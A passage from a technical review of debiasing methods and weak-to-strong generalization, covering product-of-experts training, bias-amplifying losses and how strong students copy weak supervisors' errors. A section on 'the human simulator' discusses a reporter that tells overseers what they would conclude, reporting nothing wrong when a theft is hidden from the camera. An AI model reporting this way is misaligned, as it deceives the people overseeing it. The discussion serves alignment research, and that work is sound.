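Clark and colleagues (2020) had found that freezing a fairly capable small model and using it as the bias-only model led to poor results. Their alternative, mixed capacity ensembling, trains both models at once with the loss

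$$L = \text{CE}(\text{product}) + 0.2\,\text{CE}(\text{small model}),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy against the label. A pattern that either model could learn reduces both terms if the small model learns it, but only the first if the large model does. Training therefore tends to put simple patterns in the small model and leave the rest to the large one.

Both models might still learn the same cue. To discourage this, Clark and colleagues refit a simple classifier on each model's output during training, so that each model on its own predicts the label as well as it can. Suppose a cue indicates one of two equally common labels with probability 0.8. If both models use the cue, each assigns that label a probability of 0.8 and the product assigns it 0.94, which is too confident. Removing the cue from one model lowers the loss.

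| Test where the shortcut fails | Ordinary training | Joint training | Bias-only model for the named bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits on coloured backgrounds | 67.8 | 81.2 | 84.6 |
| VQA-CP v2 | 57.7 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| MultiNLI, hard subset | 75.6 | 77.6 | 79.8 |
| HANS | 61.0 | 64.4 | 67.9 |
| Animals on misleading backgrounds | 78.4 | 80.0 | 87.7 |

Joint training achieved more than 80% of the gain obtained with a named bias on VQA-CP, about half of it on the two inference tests and 17% on the animal photographs. When both models had the same capacity, results were often worse than without any debiasing. The model meant to learn only the shortcuts then matched or beat the main model on ordinary data, so it had apparently learned the task too.

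### Amplifying what a model learns first

A model can also start out biased simply because it learns easy patterns early. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, train two image classifiers side by side and exaggerate this tendency in one of them. That classifier's loss is the generalised cross-entropy

$$L = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,q}}{q},$$

where *p*ᵧ is the probability of the correct label and *q* lies between 0 and 1. Its gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by *p*ᵧ to the power *q*. At *q* = 0.7, an example at probability 0.9 counts 0.93 and one at 0.1 counts 0.20, so the classifier concentrates on examples that it already gets right.

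The debiased classifier trains on the same examples with ordinary cross-entropy and the weight

$$W = \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{biased}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{biased}} + \text{CE}_{\text{debiased}}}.$$

Suppose the debiased classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.6. The example's weight is 0.09 if the biased classifier gives that label a probability of 0.95, and 0.85 if the biased classifier gives it 0.05.

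On a set of coloured digits where the colour matched the digit in 99% of the training images, this raised accuracy from 50.3 to 74.0% on test images in which every combination of digit and colour was equally common. A method that used labels for the colours reached 71.3%. The gain disappeared without the amplification. When the biased classifier used ordinary cross-entropy, it also learned something about the digits, and the debiased classifier scored 49.9%.

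Nam and colleagues also tested the assumption behind the method by swapping the target and the shortcut. A classifier trained to recognise digits reached 50.3% accuracy when colour was correlated with the digit in training, and 96.4% when it was not. The same correlation barely affected a classifier trained to recognise colour, which reached 99.97% with it and 100% without it. They found the same pattern in photographs when they swapped the object with the type of image corruption. Nam and colleagues conclude that a correlated cue harms a classifier only if the cue is easier to learn than the target.

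*Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) reports a similar asymmetry in chest X-rays. A network trained to detect pneumonia quickly learned to recognise an X-ray's source, but a network trained to recognise the source showed almost no sign of relying on the patient's health.

### A separate bias-only model for each class

A bias-only model's probabilities for the three labels must sum to 1. If a pair has no negation and little word overlap, the model may assign low probability to both contradiction and entailment, which leaves neutral with a high probability even though no shortcut points to it. Product-of-experts training then treats a neutral pair of this kind as one that a shortcut solves.

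Jeon and colleagues avoid this competition with a separate classifier for each label:

1. Train an auxiliary model with 4 million parameters on the full task.
2. For each label, train another model of that size to answer whether an example has the label or not.
3. Give more weight to examples of that label on which the auxiliary model is confident and right, and to examples of other labels on which it does badly.
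4. Turn the classifiers' scores into probabilities with a softmax, freeze the classifiers and use the result as the bias-only model in a product of experts.

The weights in step 3 have an exponent α that controls how strongly they amplify the bias. For the entailment classifier, the weights favour entailments that are easy to guess and discourage learning the shortcuts for other labels.

BERT trained this way scored 72.6% on HANS, compared with 67.9% when trained with a single small bias-only model. Its accuracy on MultiNLI was 82.7% instead of 83.3%. The gain over a single model was 2.4 points on FEVER's symmetric test and 11.7 points on PAWS, a test of question pairs with misleading word overlap. Jeon and colleagues attribute the PAWS gain to the amplification, because the underlying task has only two labels.

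Using more models does not explain the gain. Combining three ordinary bias-only models also gave 67.9% on HANS. Amplification alone raised this to 68.5%, separate classifiers alone to 70.0%, and both together to 72.6%.

Chance may account for part of the improvement, though. More than half of it comes from misleading pairs with rearranged words, where accuracy rose from 66.0 to 83.7%. *Learning from others' mistakes* reports the 66.0 as an average over six runs, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Jeon and colleagues averaged five runs, which is few for results that vary this much.

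### What a limited model learns besides shortcuts

A small model learns whatever patterns are simple, including valid ones. In visual question answering, for example, a question that starts with "How many" needs a number as its answer. Clark and colleagues worried that the small model would learn such rules and the large one would not. They let the small model rule out very unlikely answers at test time, which raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 66.1% to 68.4%.

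Limited models also score higher than their known shortcuts can explain. Utama and colleagues trained ten such models on different random samples of MultiNLI. Nine scored between 61 and 65%, and one failed to learn anything. On examples that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong, the other nine scored 48 to 50%, well above the one third expected from guessing. Some of that accuracy could come from word overlap or unidentified shortcuts. But they scored 56 to 59% on examples where a word-overlap model fails, so they had probably also learned some of the actual task.

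Product-of-experts training can remove useful knowledge, as it did in question answering. Training BERT in a product with TinyBERT lowered its F1 on ordinary SQuAD data from 88.7 to 83.1 and raised its score on Adversarial SQuAD only from 54.0 to 54.9. Adding back some ordinary cross-entropy loss improved both scores, to 86.5 and 56.8. The researchers suspect that TinyBERT had learned more useful information here than on MultiNLI.

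The methods also assume that, without intervention, the main model would use the same shortcuts as the biased model. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tested this on MultiNLI and FEVER. In about a third to a half of the examples, the biased model did not predict the main model's behavior, and the two relied on clearly different parts of the input. This held for both partial-input and limited models. Amirkhani and Pilehvar conclude that giving such examples less weight wastes training data.

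### The knowledge hidden in the settings

Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their method still requires knowing beforehand whether the bias is easier to learn than the task. They call this yes-or-no knowledge, much easier to obtain than labels for the bias. Deciding how limited the biased model should be also requires knowledge.

Clark and colleagues set the weight of 0.2 using examples on which the shortcut fails. The same value worked in all their experiments, but the small model's design varied. For the animal photographs, they made it a branch of the large network. A branch after the first block of layers worked, one after the second worked less well, and one after the third did harm. For MultiNLI, branches from BERT's third or sixth layer gave no improvement, so they built a separate small model. They would have had little basis for choosing among these designs without a test that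 exposes the shortcut.

Utama and colleagues used only training data to choose their settings, but their target of 60 to 70% accuracy is a guess about how far shortcuts alone can get. It is about twice the guessing rate for MultiNLI's three labels but only 1.3 times the rate for a task with two labels. The number of training steps also matters in Jeon and colleagues' method. Stopping the per-class models after 2,000 steps gave 68.0% on HANS, and stopping after 10,000 gave 71.0%. Their amplification exponent ranges from 0.01 to 0.3 across tasks, and they leave tuning it without information about the bias to future work.

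Tuning on ordinary validation data can select the wrong settings. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) tested two methods on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading correlations. One was Nam and colleagues' method, and the other was Just Train Twice, which trains a model briefly and then gives extra weight to the examples it got wrong in a second round of training. For both methods, the settings with the highest average validation accuracy produced models about as biased as ordinary training did. The validation set contained the same shortcut as the training set, so models that used the shortcut scored well. Accuracy also fell for a while as a model unlearned the shortcut, which could lead someone to stop training too early.

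Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measure the damage as the "price of unawareness", which is the accuracy on the worst group of examples under the best possible setting, divided by the same accuracy under the setting that ordinary validation selects. If these accuracies were 80% and 50%, the price would be 1.6. Their own method avoids the choice of setting by recording every example's loss throughout training, splitting each class into two clusters by these histories, and repeating examples from the smaller cluster until both are equally large. This still assumes that the smaller cluster contains the examples on which the shortcut fails.

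Another approach is to build the validation score from the biased model. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) groups validation examples by their true label and the biased model's prediction, then averages accuracy over the groups. This requires true labels but no bias labels, and the score is only as reliable as the biased model.

A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no critical re-evaluation of the language experiments. The concern about validation recurs in recent work on images. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) points out that methods which first identify the bias with an auxiliary model need bias labels to decide when to stop training that model, before it memorises the exceptions. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) reran Just Train Twice and Nam and colleagues' method on two image datasets, choosing settings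 by average validation accuracy. A method in which a human expert chooses the concepts to remove had better worst-group accuracy than either.

The assumption still works for very simple planted cues. In *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026), a model trained for a single pass on coloured digits predicted the colour almost perfectly. Using its predictions to debias a network raised accuracy from 66.1 to 90.4% when the colour matched the digit in 99.7% of the training images. However, the training set must include some images where the cue does not match the label. *BiasEdit* (2026) reports that when the cue matches every training label, existing methods often score below chance on images where the cue points to the wrong label.

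### When the truth is easier to learn than the error

In all of these experiments, the training labels are mostly correct. With weak labels, the supervisor's error corresponds to the colour in Nam and colleagues' digits, and the truth corresponds to the digit. A limited model then learns mainly the error only if the error is simpler than the truth. That is more plausible for a grader's length bias than for a small language model's mistakes.

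Suppose a weak supervisor labels 1,000 questions that a simple, valid rule answers correctly. The supervisor gets 900 right and makes mistakes on the other 100 for no simple reason. A limited model learns the rule and gives the right answer a probability of 0.9. In product-of-experts training, the pushes from the right and wrong labels then cancel, as they did for the word "not", so the student learns nothing about the rule, which ordinary training would have taught it. If the limited model is overconfident, the student learns the opposite of the rule.

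Generalised cross-entropy comes from research on noisy labels. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* explains that the loss helps a model fit the easy examples because those tend to have clean labels. Debiasing uses the same loss to find easy examples so that they can be given less weight. These two interpretations of easy examples conflict even on MultiNLI. A product of experts gives the most influence to TinyBERT's confident errors, which an appendix to *Learning from others' mistakes* places in a "hard-to-learn" region of the dataset. Earlier work found that this region contains a significant proportion of mislabelled examples.

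A few true labels could show which interpretation fits a particular supervisor. One would train a limited model on the weak labels, find the examples where it confidently disagrees with them, and check a random sample of those against true labels. Suppose half of all long essays are good, and the grader passes 90% of the good ones and 70% of the bad ones. A limited model that passes every long essay disagrees with the grader only on the long essays that the grader fails, and 75% of those are bad. The grader is right in most of these disagreements, which indicates that the limited model has learned a shortcut. In the example with the simple rule, the limited model is right in every disagreement, so using it as the bias-only model would remove what the student ought to learn.

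## Which supervisor errors strong students learn

A bias-only model may account for only some of a supervisor's mistakes. The student may still pick up the others if it can learn them from the weak labels.

### Errors that the bias-only model misses

Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 answers and gets 200 wrong. A bias-only model built on length predicts 120 of the wrong labels. The other 80 have other causes, such as a topic the supervisor misunderstands. Assume that the student knows the right answers and that training with the bias-only model removes the whole effect of length. Assume also that the student doesn't overcorrect. Clark and colleagues' main model did overcorrect when their planted token was reliable in only some examples.

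If the student can learn the pattern behind the other 80 errors, it repeats them and gets 920 of 1,000 answers right, or 92%. If those errors have no pattern it can learn, it can reach 100%. With a ceiling of 100%, the PGR is 0.6 in the first case and 1 in the second.

The benefit of the bias-only model also depends on which errors the student would have copied without it. If the student would have copied only the 120 length errors, the bias-only model raises its accuracy from 88% to 100%. If the student would have copied only the other 80 errors, its accuracy stays at 92%.

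### Agreement, overfitting and the size of the student

In their 2023 experiments, Burns and colleagues measured copying by agreement, the share of test examples on which student and supervisor give the same answer. For tasks with two labels, agreement has a simple relation to accuracy. Where the supervisor is right, agreeing with it and being right are the same thing. Where it is wrong, the student does one or the other. If the supervisor's accuracy is *w* and the student repeats a share *c* of its errors, then

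$$\text{agreement} - \text{student's accuracy} = (1-w)(2c-1).$$

Agreement above the student's own accuracy therefore means that the student repeats more than half of the supervisor's errors. Agreement above the supervisor's accuracy also sets a minimum on the share of errors the student repeats. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the student agrees with it 75% of the time, both give the same wrong answer at least 15% of the time. The supervisor is wrong 40% of the time, so the student repeats at least 37.5% of its errors.

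After ordinary training, the students' agreement with the supervisor was consistently high, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, on the language datasets, the chess puzzles and the preference data. The students therefore repeated some of the supervisor's errors in all three settings, but this doesn't prove they learned them from the supervisor. With two labels, any mistake on a wrongly labelled example counts as agreement, and a question that is hard for a small model may also be hard for a large one. The chess results are better evidence of copying, because a position offers many wrong moves and the student has to choose the same one to agree with the supervisor.

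The timing of the mistakes also suggests that students copy the supervisor's errors. Students saw each comparison in the preference data only once. Accuracy typically rose throughout training when student and supervisor were close in size, but when the gap was large, it often rose at first and then began to fall well before the student had seen all the data. Stopping at peak accuracy, which requires true labels to identify, would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points. On the language datasets, it would have added 15 points over training to the end and 10 over stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels. Burns and colleagues note that these peak scores may be slightly too high because the measurements are noisy.

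A student that repeats errors in its answers can still contain the information needed to correct them. Burns and colleagues checked this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. A probe trained on true labels scored 72% on average on the original models. After they fine-tuned the models on weak labels, a new probe trained on true labels scored 78%, well above the students' own answers. Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels gave 82%. Training on weak labels had thus made the right answers easier to read from the activations, but reading them still required true labels.

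Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors, even though they have more capacity to fit whatever labels they get. The trend was strongest on examples that the supervisor got wrong, and it also appeared when Burns and colleagues measured cross-entropy instead of accuracy. They suggest that the errors of smaller pretrained models may be hard for larger ones to fit, at least with limited data. Another possible reason is that larger models can already answer more of the questions correctly. Both would reduce agreement with the supervisor's wrong labels, so measuring agreement alone can't distinguish between them.

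Lower agreement also doesn't guarantee a better result. On the chess puzzles, larger students agreed less with their supervisor but had lower PGR. Fine-tuning on labels from very weak supervisors even made some students perform worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Agreement varies with the kind of error as well as with the student, so Burns and colleagues also ran tests in which they controlled the errors. The first used one mid-sized model's activations on SciQ, a set of science questions. Each weak supervisor was a linear classifier that used only some of these activations as features, and the student was a linear classifier that could use all of them. The student could therefore reproduce any supervisor exactly by giving zero weight to the features that supervisor didn't use.

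They compared three kinds of weak labels:

- With labels from these supervisors, students improved very little, and agreement was substantially higher than the supervisor's accuracy. It stayed below 100%, probably because the students had limited data and light regularisation.
- With true labels flipped at random until they were only as accurate as the supervisors' labels, students became substantially more accurate than their labels.
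- With labels from a supervisor that used 300 features, plus random flips, the student ended close to the accuracy that the supervisor had before the flips. It had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

The second test used the language datasets. Burns and colleagues started from true labels and flipped as many as the weak supervisor got wrong. In different versions, they flipped the labels of random examples, the longest or shortest texts, the examples on which a strong model trained on true labels was least confident, or those it got right with the most confidence. The labels were always equally accurate, but the students' results varied widely. With the supervisor's real errors, students often improved first and learned the errors later. With errors on the longest texts, they overfitted much faster. With random errors, they often kept improving throughout training.

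The students thus quickly picked up a rule based on length, but a bias-only model that sees only length may not correct for it. The essay grader favours "pass" on long essays, whereas flipping makes every right label on a long text wrong, in both directions. If the two labels are equally common among long texts, the bias-only model gives each a probability of 0.5 and has no effect on training. An error channel could represent the flips, with an error rate of 100% for the longest texts and 0% for the rest. A model of the errors therefore needs the right form, in addition to including the feature that goes with them.

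The third test made the weak labels as easy as possible to copy. Burns and colleagues added the weak label to every question as somebody's opinion, such as "I think this is correct", and then asked the model for its own answer. The average PGR was 0.002 after ordinary training, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. With their main confidence loss, it was 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks. That loss still helped on several tasks, but the 0.046 average is smaller than its reported uncertainty of 0.108.

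A bias-only model can't help the student here. If it reads only the added sentence, it predicts every weak label, and a product of experts then leaves the student nothing to learn. One could instead delete the sentence before training. The error would be much harder to correct if the student could work out the supervisor's answer from the question itself, because there would be no separate cue to delete.

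### When copying one mistake causes others

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains that a student may correct its supervisor's mistakes, even though its training rewards copying them, when it can't fit those mistakes without making others. Suppose one film review has the wrong weak label and nine paraphrases of it have the right one. A student that treats paraphrases alike has to give all ten the same label. It would disagree with nine weak labels if it copied the mistake but only one if it corrected it, so the training loss favours the correction.

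The theory generalises this with two quantities, robustness and expansion. A robust student gives an example and its neighbours the same label. The neighbours can be paraphrases or other inputs that ought to count as similar. Expansion, *c*, describes how well correctly labelled examples connect to wrongly labelled ones. Suppose *c* is 1 and the student is right on 80% of the correctly labelled examples. The neighbours of the examples it gets right then include more than 80% of the wrongly labelled ones, and a robust student gets those right too.

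For the examples of one true class, Lang and colleagues prove that

$$\text{err}(f, y) \;\le\; \text{err}(f, \tilde y) + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right) + \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,\rho .$$

Here err(*f*, *y*) is the student's true error rate, err(*f*, *ỹ*) is how often it disagrees with the weak labels, α is the share of weak labels that are wrong (which must be below one half), and ρ is the share of examples on which the student isn't robust. Suppose α is 0.2, *c* is 1 and the student is robust everywhere. If it disagrees with 20% of the weak labels, its error is at most 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, half the supervisor's. No student can fit the weak labels perfectly under these conditions, because the bound on its error would then be −0.1.

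A student without suitable neighbours gets no such protection. In one example, the supervisor is a rule that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can put all its weight on those two words and copy the rule exactly.

Lang and colleagues tested a similar rule, which compares how often the two words occur, on film reviews from IMDb. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns text into a list of numbers. On the negative reviews that the rule labeled, the rule was wrong 11% of the time and the student 4%. On the positive ones, the rule was wrong 33% of the time and the student 35%. Measured expansion was 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones, and a tighter version of the bound guaranteed an improvement only for the negative ones.

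The student disagreed with the weak labels on 12% of the negative reviews and 29% of the positive ones. The agreement formula then implies that it repeated about 14% of the rule's errors on negative reviews and about 59% on positive ones. On positive reviews it also got about 23% of the correctly labelled examples wrong, and these new errors outnumbered the ones it corrected. A student can thus correct many of its supervisor's errors without becoming more accurate. These shares are approximate because the published figures are the worst of five training runs and may come from different runs.

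The theory is less encouraging for the essay grader. The neighbours of a long, weak essay are mostly other long, weak essays, and the grader passes 70% of those. Copying the grader's error on one of them helps the student fit the grader's labels on the others. The student would correct the error only if it treated a padded essay and its shorter version as neighbours. Pretraining or adding edited copies to the training data might make it do so.

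Other theories also relate a student's improvement to what the student doesn't fit. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) quotes an inequality in which the student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the student's "misfit" to the weak labels, plus a remainder. A student that copies the supervisor perfectly has no misfit, so the inequality doesn't guarantee that it improves. The paper notes that such analyses often assume the student can represent the truth, and that they don't explain why the effect usually requires a larger student. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) objects that abstract frameworks like these typically don't guarantee that gradient-based training will find the better solution.

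Linear students show the same dependence on the kind of error. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The only difference is whether the supervisors' larger error lies outside what the student can represent.

### More labels and larger students

If a student outperforms its supervisor because it can't represent the supervisor's errors, a more capable student might lose that advantage, given enough weak labels to learn the errors from. The clearest evidence from language models is in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), which trained students on the outputs of teacher models, using between 8 and 512 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Students larger than their teacher outperformed it only when the data were limited. With enough tokens, the student's cross-entropy rose again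 until it matched the teacher's.

The proposed explanation is that a larger student can represent everything the teacher does, so once it has seen the teacher's outputs on enough kinds of input, it matches the teacher on all of them. According to the paper, this explains only what happens with unlimited data, not why the student outperforms its teacher with less data. The experiment also measured overall fit to text, so it doesn't show which errors the students learned first. It used far more data than Burns and colleagues, who fine-tuned each chess student on 50,000 puzzles.

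In a simpler model, the amount of data alone can produce this pattern. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study linear regression in which teacher and student have the same capacity and the same training rule, without early stopping or regularisation. The student is trained on *m* inputs labelled by the teacher. It learns too little of the signal when *m* is small, and it also learns the teacher's noise when *m* is large, so it outperforms the teacher only for intermediate values of *m*. Under some conditions that range extends to every *m* below the number of parameters, and under others it splits into two.

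When the student had more features than the teacher, the result depended on whether labels or the student's width (its number of features) was scarcer. If labels were scarcer, improvement occurred only within a limited range of *m*. If width was scarcer, the student had to exceed a minimum width, and additional labels helped. A larger student therefore doesn't always copy more of the teacher's errors. The errors in this model come from noise in the teacher's training data, so they are easier to correct than a grader's preference for long essays.

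A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that repeats Burns and colleagues' agreement measurements with newer language models. The closest result is Matton and colleagues' planted-opinion experiment, in which the training labels were correct. It shows that fairly recent models readily copy an opinion they can see, but it doesn't show that they learn to predict a supervisor's errors from the question alone.

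### The human simulator

In the extreme case, a student learns to predict everything its supervisor would say. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this possibility with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A prediction model forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a planned series of actions. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so the picture would look fine to a person. One therefore trains an additional part of the model, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People who watch the footage in simple situations provide the training answers.

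Two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator puts the prediction model's information about the vault into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the footage. As long as the human labelers make no mistakes, both reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. If the labelers make even one mistake, the simulator fits the labels better because it repeats the mistake. When a plan hides a theft from the camera, the translator reports the theft, but the simulator reports that nothing is wrong.

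In the example with 1,000 labels, a student that always answers correctly disagrees with 200 of them, and one that perfectly simulates the supervisor disagrees with none. A bias-only model for length reduces the simulator's advantage from 200 labels to 80. A student that can predict all of the supervisor's judgements can still fit the labels better by learning the remaining 80 errors too, even if they look irregular to a simpler model. Answering correctly would fit the labels as well as any other strategy only if the bias-only model predicted all 200 errors.

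But the solution that training finds doesn't depend on loss alone. A simulator needs a detailed model of the supervisor, and if the student already knows the answers, learning that model may be harder than learning to report them. Christiano and colleagues present the simulator as a counterexample to a training method rather than as a prediction, because they are looking for methods that work even in the worst case. They write that it isn't obvious which of the two reporters training would find.

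Experiments with small supervisors probably understate the risk that strong students will learn their supervisors' errors. Burns and colleagues point out that their students had no pretraining in imitating weak models, whereas future models will have learned from large amounts of human writing and will probably be good at predicting what people say. Larger students copied fewer errors from a small language model, but they might copy more from human supervisors.

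One could try to avoid the problem by training only on questions that people answer reliably. Burns and colleagues tested the value of easy examples by fine-tuning models on correctly solved chess puzzles with difficulty ratings below a cutoff between 800 and 1,300. The fine-tuned models did better than untuned ones on the test set as a whole, but about as well or slightly worse on puzzles rated 2,000 or more. The labels contained no errors for a model to imitate, so the experiment doesn't test for simulation, but it shows that error-free labels on easy problems may not improve performance on hard ones.

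### Separating predicted from unpredicted errors

Agreement and PGR don't distinguish errors that the bias-only model predicts from the others. A small extension of the agreement measurement would:

1. Take test examples with known answers and collect the supervisor's labels for them.
2. For each wrong label, subtract the bias-only model's log-odds from the supervisor's. If this changes the label to the right one, the bias-only model predicts the error. A long, weak essay that the grader passes with log-odds of 0.7 belongs in this group if the bias-only model supplies 1.5.
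3. Count how often the student repeats the wrong label, separately for predicted and unpredicted errors.
4. Do the same for a student trained on the weak labels in the ordinary way and for one trained on true labels.

The student trained on true labels shows how many of these questions are hard even with correct labels. The table gives invented results for the 1,000 answers from the start of this section, and its first three rows count each student's mistakes.

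| Test examples | Ordinary training on weak labels | Training with the bias-only model | Training on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 predicted errors | 90 | 12 | 6 |
| 80 unpredicted errors | 40 | 40 | 12 |
| 800 right labels | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 85.0% | 92.8% | 96.2% |

In this case, the bias-only model has removed nearly all the copying it could. Of the 40 unpredicted errors that remain, about 12 would probably have occurred anyway, so about 28 come from the supervisor. The PGR rises from 0.31 to 0.79. A student that made 52 mistakes on the predicted errors and none on the unpredicted ones would have the same accuracy and PGR, but its improvement would come mostly from something other than the bias-only model, perhaps longer training or a different stopping point.

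The row for correct supervisor labels shows overcorrection. For example, a student that learns to mark down long essays regardless of quality makes new mistakes on long essays that the grader was right to pass. In tasks with more than two labels, one should also count how often the student gives the same wrong answer as the supervisor, since that is better evidence of copying than a different wrong answer.

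This measurement requires many true labels. If unpredicted errors make up 8% of the examples, finding 80 of them requires about 1,000 test examples, and a repetition rate of 50% among those 80 has a standard error of about 5.6 percentage points. With 250 test examples, the standard error is about 11 points, which is too large to detect most plausible differences between training methods. Where people can't check the answers, researchers have to measure repetition on other tasks with known answers and assume that the supervisor makes similar errors there.

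## Noise-robust losses and error models on weak-to-strong benchmarks

Most methods for keeping strong students from copying a weak supervisor's errors do not model those errors. They use some sign that a label may be wrong, such as the student's disagreement with it, to decide whether to downweight, drop or replace the label.

### The auxiliary confidence loss

The main method in Burns and colleagues' 2023 experiments strengthens the answers that the student already gives. For a task with two labels, let *w* be the supervisor's probability that an answer is correct and *p* the student's. The student trains with cross-entropy towards the target

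$$q = (1-\alpha)\,w + \alpha\,\hat p ,$$

where $\hat p$ is 1 if *p* is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

Suppose the student gives an answer a probability of 0.6 and the supervisor gives it 0.3. Ordinary training pushes the student's log-odds by 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.30. If 0.6 is above the threshold and α is 0.75, the target is 0.825 and the push is +0.225, so the student moves further from its supervisor. At this α, the target is at least 0.75 even if the supervisor gives the answer a probability of 0. The student therefore has to learn the task from the weak labels early, while α is still small.

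The threshold moves so that exactly half of the examples in each batch lie above it. This keeps the student from giving every example the same answer, but it assumes that the two labels are equally common. When they aren't, Burns and colleagues would estimate the proportions from the weak labels. If those labels came from a lenient essay grader, the estimate would include the undeserved passes.

The confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, but it did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students. It also made students copy the supervisor less. In the few settings where it worked best, agreement with the supervisor fell below the student's accuracy, meaning the student repeated fewer than half of the supervisor's errors. When supervisor and student differed greatly in size,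 stopping at peak accuracy would have added only about 5 percentage points of PGR with the confidence loss, compared with 15 in ordinary training.

EleutherAI tested the confidence loss with open models from 2024, using Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters as the supervisor and Llama 3 with 8 billion as the student. They excluded four of the 25 datasets, on which every model was nearly perfect. The confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the other 21, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.135 in a test of the mean difference and 0.079 in a rank-based test). If each dataset were a coin flip, 16 or more wins would occur only about 1.3% of the time, so the drops on the other five datasets must have tended to be larger than the gains.

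That result is consistent with the 80% figure. EleutherAI estimated where its two models would fall on the scale used by Burns and colleagues, who had also found that the loss made little difference there. The estimate depends on a guess about GPT-4's size.

The confidence loss requires no knowledge of the supervisor's errors, but the student's early predictions must be better than the weak labels. If the student already favours long answers, or learns to while α is small, the loss reinforces that preference too. This may be why the loss recovered so little when Burns and colleagues wrote the weak label into the question.

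### Losses that discount doubtful labels

Generalised cross-entropy, which Nam and colleagues used to amplify a bias, was designed for noisy labels. It reduces the influence of labels to which the student assigns low probability. Burns and colleagues found that it did not improve on ordinary cross-entropy.

They also tried adding random noise to the weak labels. Students then matched the original labels less well, especially early in training, but didn't end up more accurate. Random flips weaken a systematic error without reversing it. If the grader passes 67% of the long, weak essays and someone flips a fifth of all marks at random, 60% of those essays are still marked "pass". Stronger weight decay, dropout and low-rank updates, which all limit how much a model can change, brought no significant gain. Neither did training the student to answer rephrased questions consistently. These trials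 were preliminary, and the team didn't fully tune each method.

Reverse cross-entropy has done better in a more recent test. It swaps the roles of the two models:

$$L = -\sum_c p_c \ln w_c .$$

With two labels, this loss's push on the student's log-odds is *p*(1 − *p*) times the supervisor's log-odds, where *p* is the student's probability. If the supervisor is undecided, at 0.5, the push is zero, whereas ordinary cross-entropy gives a student at 0.9 a push of −0.40. If the supervisor is at 0.3, the push on the same student is −0.08, compared with −0.60 under cross-entropy. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* reports that adding this loss to ordinary cross-entropy consistently improved students.

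The benefit depends on the supervisor being unsure about the examples it gets wrong. A grader who confidently passes long, weak essays pushes the student strongly toward the wrong label under either loss. With enough training on reverse cross-entropy alone, a student would become certain of whichever label the supervisor gives the highest probability.

### Dropping and replacing labels

Burns and colleagues found that filtering by the supervisor's confidence helped only when the weak labels were very inaccurate. EleutherAI instead trained probes (simple classifiers) to predict the weak labels from the student's internal activations, taken from the middle layer of Llama 3. One probe was a logistic regression and the other took a vote among the 50 most similar examples. They then either dropped the 10% of examples where the probe's prediction differed most from the weak label, or replaced all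 the weak labels with the probe's predictions. Both methods did worse overall than ordinary weak-to-strong training, although they helped on some datasets. EleutherAI also had the trained student relabel the data for a fresh copy of itself, twice in a row, but this gave no consistent improvement.

A probe trained on weak labels learns any systematic error that is easy to read from the activations. For the essay grader, the probe would predict a pass for every long essay, so among those essays it would disagree only with the fails. With the pass rates used earlier, most of those fails are correct, so the filter would remove mostly correct labels and keep the undeserved passes. EleutherAI suggests another explanation, that ordinary training may already bring out nearly all of the student's knowledge of these tasks.

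Filtering worked better in a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, who paired five pretrained image models as supervisors and students. They trained only each model's final classifier, using four sets of pictures with spurious correlations, including birds on typical and untypical backgrounds. The supervisor either learned from a sample with few or no unusual pictures and labelled a balanced set for the student, or learned from a balanced sample and labelled a skewed set. Students gained less over their supervisors as the supervisor's and student's sets differed more in their share of unusual pictures. When the supervisor had learned from the skewed sample, giving the student more balanced pictures reduced the gain, as their theory predicts.

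Their remedy comes after ordinary weak-to-strong training:

1. Keep the examples on which the student is most confident.
2. Retrain the student on the supervisor's labels for those examples, using generalised cross-entropy.

Average accuracy rose in 67 of 70 comparisons. The mean relative improvement ranged from 4.3% to 11.7% across the four datasets. Going from 80% to 84% accuracy, for example, is a 5% relative improvement. On the worst-performing group of pictures, the mean relative improvement ranged from 3.8% to 21.1% across the three datasets that had such a group.

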